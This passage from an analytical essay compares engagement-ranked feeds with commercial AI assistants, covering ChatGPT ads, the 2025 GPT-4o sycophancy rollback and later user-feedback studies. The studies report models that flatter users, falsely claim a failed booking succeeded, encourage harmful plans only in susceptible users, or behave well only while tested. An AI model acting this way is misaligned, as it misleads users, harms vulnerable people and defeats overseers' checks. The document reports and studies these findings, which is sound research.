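In this study, Carroll and colleagues simulated both the recommenders and the users, and chose settings in which manipulation would be rewarded. They warn that it won't be rewarded in every setting, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless announced in a news item that the study had revealed that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences".

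### What researchers have seen in real feeds

The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) disputed Russell's claim that these systems were already changing what users want. It accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do so, but argued that changing what people want is hard, and that any resulting gain in clicks would probably be small compared with noise and with the gain from showing people things they already like.

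Ordinary training will favour extreme posts that get clicks straight away, even if nobody's views change, so finding such posts in a feed doesn't answer this objection. To confirm Russell's explanation, researchers would need to show that a feed got less engagement than it could have early on, changed what its users wanted, and got more engagement later because of that change. None of the studies described here has shown all of this in a deployed system.

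Some evidence supports parts of Russell's argument. The X experiment found that people kept following accounts they had discovered through the ranked feed, and the study of phone use found that using apps now makes people want to use them more later. Real feeds can therefore have lasting effects on users. But neither study showed that these effects made users more predictable, or that training had favoured them for that reason. On YouTube, slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views, which is hard to reconcile with the scale of the consequences Russell described.

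Vendrov, an early advocate of work on this problem, also became less confident. He and Nixon added the 2021 note about weak evidence to their 2019 essay after a reader's criticism. Vendrov replied to the reader that he had come to agree over the previous year and should have made his uncertainty clearer. He still thought it was worth building feeds around what people endorse on reflection, since that could help even if existing feeds did little harm.

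### How large the miss was

Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend about 100 million person-years annually using major recommenders, and guessed that better-aligned ones would improve that time by 1%. This gave a loss equivalent to one million years of healthy life every year, though they said the true figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. The loss could therefore range from a trivial share of the value of the time people spend to all of it.

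The later experiments make the top of that range look very unlikely for the average adult. People felt only slightly better after leaving Facebook, and Twitter users liked the ranked tweets about as much as the newest ones. An engagement ranking that had drifted far from what people want should have done much worse. By that standard, engagement came close to what users wanted, both in its effect on most users' mood and in most of the posts it showed them.

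Engagement was a worse proxy for how users wanted to spend their time. By the phone study's estimate, self-control problems caused about a third of app use, and many students would have paid to get rid of TikTok for everyone. The best evidence includes little on children or on rare but severe harm, and the effect on public life is still uncertain.

Comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one can also make its distance from what users want look smaller than it is. In the example with roots, a feed at 1/9 and a feed at 9/1 are both worth 4.0. An experiment that moved people from one to the other would show no effect, even though both are worse than the feed at 5/5. The Twitter audit's result could mean that ranking by engagement does little harm, or that both feeds are much worse than what the company could have built.

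### Whether a more capable optimizer would do worse

The optimizers behind this record were fairly weak. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes Russell's remark that these algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" and matter because they reach billions of people. More capable optimizers could help users if they better predicted what users enjoy. In the example, a feed stuck at 1/9 needs more optimization, and nobody knows exactly where real feeds are on that path.

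The simulations suggest that selection can start to add to drift as systems improve. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, selection caused extra drift only among recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, it caused less drift than ordinary training. Planning further ahead can either reduce drift or increase it. Facebook and YouTube found that longer tests favoured better content, because people eventually tire of clickbait. But a system that plans months ahead could also gain from using the first few weeks to change what its users want.

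If the proxy stays the same and omits something important, I expect a much more capable optimizer to do worse eventually, mainly because the existing safeguards would weaken. Users might not quit a feed that had changed what they wanted, and a company would have less time to notice a problem. Suppose a feed starts with 5 units of attention and 5 of calm, moves one unit from calm to attention each month, and is reviewed every three months. By the first review it will have reached 8/2, where the true value, measured as the sum of the square roots, is 4.24, only about 5% below the best. A feed that moved three times as fast would reach 10/0 in under two months, before the first review.

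## Whether AI assistants are selected in the same way

Feeds are evidence about AI assistants only if companies build and sell the two under similar pressures. This similarity is the fifth premise of the argument from feeds, and it is much closer for some uses of assistants than for others. The table compares a typical engagement-ranked feed with a general-purpose assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude.

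| | Feed | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Advertisers | Businesses and subscribers, plus some advertisers since 2026 |
| What the user does | Scrolls through whatever comes next | Usually asks for something specific |
| Whether the user can check the result | Rarely, because the user asked for nothing in particular | Easily for a working program, hardly at all for personal advice |
| What engineers train it on | Logs of users' behaviour | Large amounts of text, then raters' judgments, written rules and success at tasks |
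| What an extra hour of use brings the company | Advertising revenue | A cost under a flat fee, revenue under pay-per-use |
| What makes leaving hard | Friends who stay | Stored memories, habits, and software that relies on one model |
| Who else may suffer | Targets of hostile posts, and the public | People affected by what users do with the answers |
| Where its goal is | In a formula that engineers wrote | In a trained network that nobody can fully interpret |

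### Who pays

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use of its models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in a year, and that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue.

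OpenAI's revenue is also shifting toward businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said around March 2026 that consumers brought in about 60% of revenue and businesses 40%, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. By August she was telling investors that businesses brought in more than consumers, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*. Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus like Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders depend on leaks and executives' remarks.

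Business customers are the best evidence for the optimistic view. A company that pays an assistant to fix software can count how many fixes pass its tests and what each one cost. Pay-per-use gives the seller a reason to encourage more use, as advertising does for a feed, but the buyer is billed for that use. By September 2026, customers were spending roughly $900 on Claude for every $100 they had spent a year earlier, counting those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of that growth may come from companies still finding out what the product is good for. Anthropic attributes its growth partly to "early-stage adoption dynamics" and doesn't expect it to continue at this rate.

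An assistant's buyer isn't always its user. A phone company might buy an assistant for its help page and be pleased when it talks customers out of refunds. Even when an employer and its staff want the same thing, measuring this month's output can miss a slow loss. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

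Consumers also matter more to the business than their share of revenue suggests. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" in its prospectus, because people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. An assistant that charms individuals could therefore win business contracts too, though employers could still check its work.

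### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and it launched them in February. The ads appear below an answer when a product fits the current conversation, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan see them. PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* reports that the $20, $200 and business plans remain ad-free.

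OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced that advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's more than one billion weekly users. Advertising made up about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. But it is growing quickly. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

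According to Storyboard18, OpenAI has promised that advertisements won't influence answers and that it will put long-term value to users ahead of short-term revenue. The promise followed reports in December 2025 that its models could prioritize sponsored content. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reports no effect on consumer trust, but the company is relying on its own measures.

Outsiders can confirm some of this. Anyone can see where the advertisements appear, and the analytics firm Similarweb estimated that about 26% of ChatGPT's responses carried one. Researchers could also ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertising, and compare how often the answers mention advertisers' products. This test would detect crude favouritism, but it would miss a change to the model that serves both kinds of account.

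Such a change could happen without breaking the promise. Suppose engineers A/B test two styles of answer, and one more often steers the conversation toward things people can buy. If the engineers choose partly by advertising revenue, that style has an advantage, even though no advertiser has influenced any answer. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI counts advertising revenue in such tests.

Anthropic has so far kept advertising out of Claude. AiNews' *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports Anthropic's view that ads don't belong in conversations involving long reasoning or sensitive subjects. People can choose between ChatGPT, which is testing ads, and Claude, which has none. Users of the big social networks never really had such a choice. Anthropic can more easily afford to go without ads, though, because most of its revenue comes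 from businesses.

### What a longer conversation is worth

A feed can show someone another post for almost nothing, but an assistant has to do a lot of computing for each answer. This gives a company that charges a flat fee a reason to keep conversations short. If an hour of use hypothetically costs the company 40 cents, a $20 subscriber who talks for 10 hours a month leaves it $16, while one who talks for 60 hours loses it $4. The company therefore earns the most from a subscriber who uses the assistant just enough to renew. ITWeb's *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (2026) relays a warning from the research firm Klover.ai that heavy users can cost OpenAI more than they pay.

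Advertising could weaken this restraint. Suppose an advertisement brings in 3 cents and appears with 26% of answers, so that the average answer earns 0.78 cents:

profit per answer = average advertising revenue − computing cost

If an answer costs 1 cent to produce, the company loses 0.22 cents on each one and would like free users to ask less. If the cost falls to half a cent, it gains 0.28 cents and would like them to ask more. Costs seem to be falling. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text has dropped 97% since the end of 2024.

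OpenAI distanced itself from the feeds' approach in August 2025. It said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It also began suggesting breaks during long sessions.

In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. As with feeds, though, people may return out of habit. OpenAI also admitted that an update earlier in 2025 had made the model too agreeable, and said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. Outsiders can see the break reminders, but not how the company weighs finished tasks against return visits when it chooses between two versions.

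### Products that people can check

Companies have also sold machine-learning products such as spam filters and navigation apps, usually with better results than the feeds that critics chose as the precedent. The users of these products are even more varied than those of feeds. A spam filter that hides a job offer or lets through 50 scams soon annoys its user, who can correct it by marking the message. Drivers know both the predicted arrival time and when they arrived. In both cases, users want a definite result and quickly learn whether they got it, so a company that improves the metric it tracks will usually also improve the product.

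These products can still harm other people. In 2018, the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of side streets to outside traffic at rush hour because navigation apps, in giving drivers the routes they wanted, kept sending commuters down those streets.

Search is a closer match for an assistant that carries advertising, since people type in what they want and see advertisements next to the results. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines against their users. Google's long-term tests did later lead it to show fewer advertisements on mobile phones. But a 2020 company study found that Google could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. A US judge cited the study in 2024 when he ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Few people would call search a disaster, but the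 study suggests that its quality didn't depend only on customers' ability to leave.

How easily people can check an assistant's answer depends on what they ask. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it at once, but someone who asks whether to take a job may never learn whether the advice was good, because they won't see how the other choice would have turned out. In such cases people can judge an answer mainly by how convincing and sympathetic it seemed.

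Companion apps are the AI assistants most like feeds. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer conversation with an invented personality, and both sell subscriptions alongside free versions. Their users come for the conversation itself, so the company can't count finished tasks to tell whether an evening's conversation was valuable or just hard to stop. Here too, long conversations cost the company more when subscribers pay a flat fee. But people who feel attached to a character have a strong reason to renew, and Denton and colleagues warn that constant affirmation and availability could make some of them dependent.

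### What the training rewards

Lerman thinks feeds' bias toward quick, emotional reactions is becoming a more urgent problem as AI moves from recommending posts to taking part in social life. How much of that bias carries over to assistants depends on where their training data come from.

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then typically show people two answers and ask which is better, and fit a second model that gives each answer a score:

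chance that a rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A is ahead by 1 point the chance is 73%, and if it is ahead by 2 it is 88%. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. The score is still a proxy, since raters may prefer an answer that is confident and wrong. But comparing two answers takes more thought than pausing on a video. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people also choose fairly deliberately, showed less bias than its News Feed. A user's quick thumbs-up mid-conversation is closer to a like on social media than to a rater's comparison of two answers.

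Developers also train on tasks with checkable results, such as programs that must pass a set of tests, and on written descriptions of how an assistant should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, says the model should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. No large feed had a target like that. Outsiders can compare an assistant's behaviour with such a document, but they can't tell how much influence the document had relative to users' ratings when the two conflicted.

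Denton and colleagues' objection to short-term ratings still applies despite most of these differences. Even testing that a program works can't show whether someone who asks an assistant for help every day will be a worse programmer in two years.

### Leaving an assistant

Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude doesn't lose touch with friends, so the trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found on TikTok mostly doesn't apply. Business customers can often leave easily too. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of Anthropic's business customers have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts this freedom with Anthropic's own commitments to its suppliers.

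Developers have used that freedom. On Vercel, a platform that gives them access to many companies' models, freely downloadable models handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received almost two-thirds of the money spent there, so customers seem to have moved easier work to the downloadable models and kept paying for difficult work, as an optimist would expect in a healthy market.

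Other companies have built themselves around one supplier. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a Zapier survey of 500 US executives, 47% of whom said their business would stop working properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service tomorrow. Zapier sells software that connects companies to many suppliers, so it benefits when they worry about depending on one. An abrupt shutdown would also be harder to handle than a planned move, which a dissatisfied customer could spread over several months.

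Memory may do more than contracts to keep consumers from switching assistants. An assistant that remembers someone's job, health and past conversations gives better answers, and a rival has to start without that information. OpenAI lists more memory among the benefits of its $8 plan. Users can ask an assistant to summarize what it has stored and then give the summary to a competitor, but the summary won't reproduce months of conversation. A renewed subscription, like a long visit to a feed, could mean either that the product is more useful or that leaving is too much trouble.

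Pressure from other people can also take a new form with AI assistants. Denton and colleagues suggest that when AI lets workers produce more, employers come to expect the extra output, so workers effectively need the tool. Each worker might then pay for an assistant even though they would prefer that nobody in the office had one.

Some harms also fall on people outside the office. Denton and colleagues note speculation that people who get answers on demand will learn less and contribute less to the public knowledge that everyone uses, including the companies that train AI. Each user saves time and loses very little, so the market wouldn't correct this even if users could switch assistants freely.

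Commercial selection also happens much faster than these harms develop. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers had time to learn whether those models wrote good code, but any effect on their skills or relationships would take longer to appear, and by then the company would be selling newer models.

### A duty of loyalty

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes a legal and moral remedy for what users can't check. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. Lange argues that developers are in this position when people use an assistant for months. Developers decide what it remembers, how it behaves and when it changes, while users can't inspect the training and become more reliant as they share more.

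Lange acknowledges that power over someone isn't enough to make a person a fiduciary, since employers have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange thinks developers do this by designing a product that seems attentive and concerned and so invites people to rely on it. They would then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These duties would be more demanding for a companion app than for a tool that answers single questions.

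On this view, a company that lets retention shape its training has a conflict of loyalty. Its options under fiduciary law are to eliminate the conflict, neutralize it or stop the activity. It could eliminate the conflict, for example, by not using return visits to choose between models.

A company could breach these duties even if nobody came to harm. A duty of loyalty could therefore apply even though researchers still disagree, after more than a decade of debate, about how much damage feeds do.

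The proposal has two weak points. It relies on the claim that a friendly design amounts to a promise, which companies would surely contest. It also faces an objection that the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen made to an earlier plan for treating online platforms as fiduciaries. Directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'. Anthropic's legal form lessens that conflict because it requires the company to balance profit against benefit to humanity, but what benefits humanity may not benefit the person using Claude.

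### Goals that nobody wrote down

Twitter's engineers could read their feed's target in a file of weights, but nobody can read a language model's goals that way. Developers write down how they reward a model, but training only adjusts billions of numbers until the model behaves in ways that earn the reward, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A coding assistant that passes every test might be aiming to write a program that works, or only to pass the tests. These goals lead to different behaviour when the assistant finds a way to pass without fixing anything. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a model uses, but they have no reliable way to list its goals.

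This could make feeds too mild a precedent. The main question with a feed was whether the written target matched what users wanted, but an assistant's learned goals may also differ from the target, and the company can't fix that by editing a number. Unlike a feed, which ranks posts by the same formula whether or not its engineers are watching, a capable model might recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Grace makes this the main exception to her hopes for learned values. Anthropic warns investors of a related problem, that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and might then have to withdraw or retrain the model.

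Feeds could also be too pessimistic a precedent for AI assistants. Their formulas contained only what someone had thought to record, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how bad the results of optimizing a formula can be when it leaves out something people value. A rater can mark down an assistant's answer for cruelty or bad taste even if nobody listed these faults in advance, and the model has already been trained on many descriptions of what people care about. Users can also tell an assistant in words that it has misunderstood them. An assistant's learned goals might therefore be closer to what people want than any weighted sum of likes and replies, although they could still miss whatever raters can't see.

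Evidence from feeds can't settle which is more likely, and it has even less bearing on whether AI systems will seek power. The worry is that a system able to plan might pursue money, influence and freedom from interference because they help with almost any goal. A feed's software can only rank posts. It can't open a bank account, copy itself to another computer or mislead the people who retrain it, so the fact that no feed has done these things is no reassurance about systems that could. The harm feeds have done isn't evidence of power-seeking either.

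Companies now sell assistants that act on their users' behalf. OpenAI's 2025 statement gives the example of ChatGPT booking a doctor's appointment while the user is away from the app. Customers will reward an assistant that finishes more of the job alone, which is the pressure toward independence that Grace described. They could punish an assistant that overreached clumsily, as they would the maker of Russell's cat-cooking robot, but they would have no reason to punish one that did its work well while it lacked the means to do anything else.

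## What happens when assistants are tuned to please or retain users

Some companies have already tuned assistants to win users' approval or keep them coming back, and the results test the fifth premise more directly than comparing business models can. The lesson of feeds applies to assistants only if users reward answers that serve them worse, training on those rewards produces more such answers, and companies release the resulting products. All three seem to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

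### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it trains ChatGPT's models. At one stage, a model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves, much as the weights on likes and replies affected what Twitter's feed showed.

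The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In this invented example, OpenAI's main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9:

total score = main signal + weight × user feedback

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
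| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 |

At any weight above 0.5, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still favours candour. OpenAI believes its update had a similar effect, weakening the influence of a main signal that had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The new signal may not have been the only cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

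Engineers had built many versions of the update, and the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported, citing four employees, that users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, some testers had doubts, and the company launched the update because users had liked it. OpenAI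 had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise, and when one asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged more serious faults, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act impulsively. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

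### What the rollback left in place

The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and it didn't want to lose those gains.

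OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they chose. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on it barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors pick which of two models' answers they prefer.

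Daily use of ChatGPT also rose, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

OpenAI found a training signal that made people use ChatGPT more, and kept using it despite warnings. This is the best evidence that commercial selection acts on assistants much as it acted on feeds. The extra thought users put into comparing two answers wasn't enough to prevent the problem. However, the rise in use doesn't prove that users were worse off, since they might have good reasons to prefer a warmer assistant.

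In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". After many users objected, the company soon restored paying subscribers' access to the old model. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, another Journal report, reports that only 0.1% of users still chatted with it each day, and that officials had privately found its potential for harm hard to contain. By then some users were trying to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

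The episode therefore supports both sides. OpenAI's A/B tests favoured a version that the company judged a mistake within three days. Customers complained, and OpenAI fixed the fault over a long weekend, as an optimist would predict. The milder sycophancy of GG lasted more than four months in the default model. Even that was corrected faster than the feeds were, since YouTube took about a year to replace clicks as its ranking measure and Facebook took about two years to change how it ranked political posts.

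I think the difference in speed comes mostly from how visible each fault was. Anyone could see that praise for a soggy cereal cafe was ridiculous, but a user whose assistant agrees with them a little too often may never notice, and may complain when it stops.

### Who was harmed, and who was grateful

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In February 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI. But reporters and lawyers collected these cases without a comparison group, and OpenAI and some others say it's unclear how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

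OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show what caused their symptoms, since some people in any group as large as its user base will be ill. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people, which OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But lonely or distressed people may use it more.

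Others say that GPT-4o helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in around 27% of the posts analysed from the campaign to save the model.

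People who sign a petition to keep a product are acting deliberately, unlike people who scroll on impulse. What the signers say they want matches what they choose, and many might endorse their attachment on reflection. So not all of this loyalty is evidence that the model's goals had drifted from what its users wanted.

### Whether people reward answers that serve them worse

Experiments can distinguish what users like from what benefits them better than the history of a single product can. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Even so, they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

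The measure isn't perfect, because some people in a conflict are right and have nothing to apologize for. But the result raises a difficulty that feeds mostly didn't. In the Twitter audit, researchers could detect a problem by asking people which political tweets they wanted, but asking people to rate a flattering answer would hide the problem, because flattery affects the rating. The other person in the conflict also bears some of the harm but doesn't rate the answer. Denton and colleagues cite such research to illustrate how conversations can feel affirming at the time but may weaken people's relationships.

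In a related 2026 field study, Anthropic researchers searched conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be weakening users' own judgment, for example by confirming a false belief or writing a personal message that the user sent unchanged. Severe cases were rare. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with these signs than to others. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgments or sent messages it wrote, which suggests that some came to regret it. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

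These users weren't randomly assigned, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern suggests which errors a longer measurement period would correct. A user who sends a bad message finds out when the reply comes, but one who has accepted a false belief may never find out, so waiting another month for their opinion wouldn't help.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to the moreishness in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. They tuned models to seek a relationship with the user to different degrees, then had people talk with these models repeatedly. People who talked with the relationship-seeking models came to want them more but not to like them more. A company that measured satisfaction by return visits would count these users as satisfied.

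### Choosing replies that bring people back

The company behind the companion app Chai openly tried to make its chatbots more engaging. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used a second model to choose among replies, without retraining the chatbot. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, the second model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

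Irvine and colleagues trained three scoring models. One predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a reply without pressing a button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen. Each model selected replies for a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares these groups with users who received replies without this selection.

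| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last model would have raised that to about 130.

Selecting for longer conversations made conversations longer, but selecting replies that users didn't reject increased retention about twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of around 4.5 percentage points, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The result fits the view that retention is a better target than time spent, since optimizing for retention would favor avoiding replies people dislike over keeping them talking. But the researchers didn't measure wellbeing, so we can't tell whether the people who kept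 coming back were glad they did.

Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings. About 84% of rated replies got the maximum of four stars, and a model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length. Ratings carry little information when most of them are the maximum, which is also why YouTube reworded its satisfaction survey.

Conversation length and return visits, two measures of engagement, can also conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that users who had very long conversations with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot, came back for fewer conversations. This is only a correlation, and some of those users may have satisfied their curiosity in one sitting. Still, it suggests that companies can't assume users who talk longer will be more loyal.

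### Learning whom to flatter

Training a chatbot can change its behavior more than choosing among its replies can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already behaved safely in nearly all their tests. Other language models simulated the users and judged its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on the conversations that got especially good or bad feedback.

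In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs or theft as they would to a therapist. When every user rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to encourage them.

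Most real people wouldn't reward that, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified the susceptible users from cues in their background, such as a description of someone as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the behaviour also emerged without such explicit descriptions.

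An invented example shows why training can favour this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of sound advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. For ordinary users, the rates are 80% and 10%.

| What the assistant does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful plans | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80.2% |

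Targeting susceptible users raises average approval by just 1.4 percentage points. In an A/B test, that would look like a modest improvement, and the average wouldn't show which users it came from. Standard tests might not detect the targeting either. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on Williams and colleagues' tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

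Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, though, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer people away from making them, which is harder to catch.

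The main weakness is that Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, because training on real people's reactions would have been costly and possibly unethical. They built the susceptibility into the simulation and tested whether training would exploit it, as Krueger and colleagues did with simulated news readers. The models were small by current standards, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The study shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products people use.

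In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou found a similar pattern when they trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. As the models got better at winning over these audiences, they generally also produced more deception or disinformation, even though they were instructed to stay truthful.

The customer here is the seller or campaign that uses the model, and it gets what it paid for. The people harmed are those who read the advertisement or speech, so the result is evidence of an externality, not of a product failing its customers. It still makes business buyers' ability to check an assistant's work less reassuring, because a seller that checks its sales figures would conclude that the deceptive model works better.

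### Goodbyes on companion apps

Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined whether popular companion apps manipulated users who said goodbye. Some replies made users feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people talking, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

This finding is as close as any in these studies to the example of the late-night scroller who meant to stop at 10.30. The user has just said they want to leave, so extra messages afterward are poor evidence of what they want. But the researchers couldn't tell why the apps behaved this way. A company might have selected these replies because they prolonged conversations, or the model might have learned them from fiction in which characters beg each other to stay.

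Manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would give up the app or speak badly of it. A company that measured only conversation length would keep the guilt-tripping, but one that measured retention might drop at least the cruder forms of it.

Companion apps can also be good for people. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which the apps reduced loneliness and improved wellbeing among people who already had moderate social networks. An app's effect may therefore depend on who uses it, and an average over all users would hide that difference.

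### Correcting the problem at a cost

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a successful correction. In October 2025, a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, director of the Stanford lab involved, praised the specific advice it gave but said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI reported that, in its own tests, a further update that month cut the rate of replies that fell short of its mental health guidelines by 65%.

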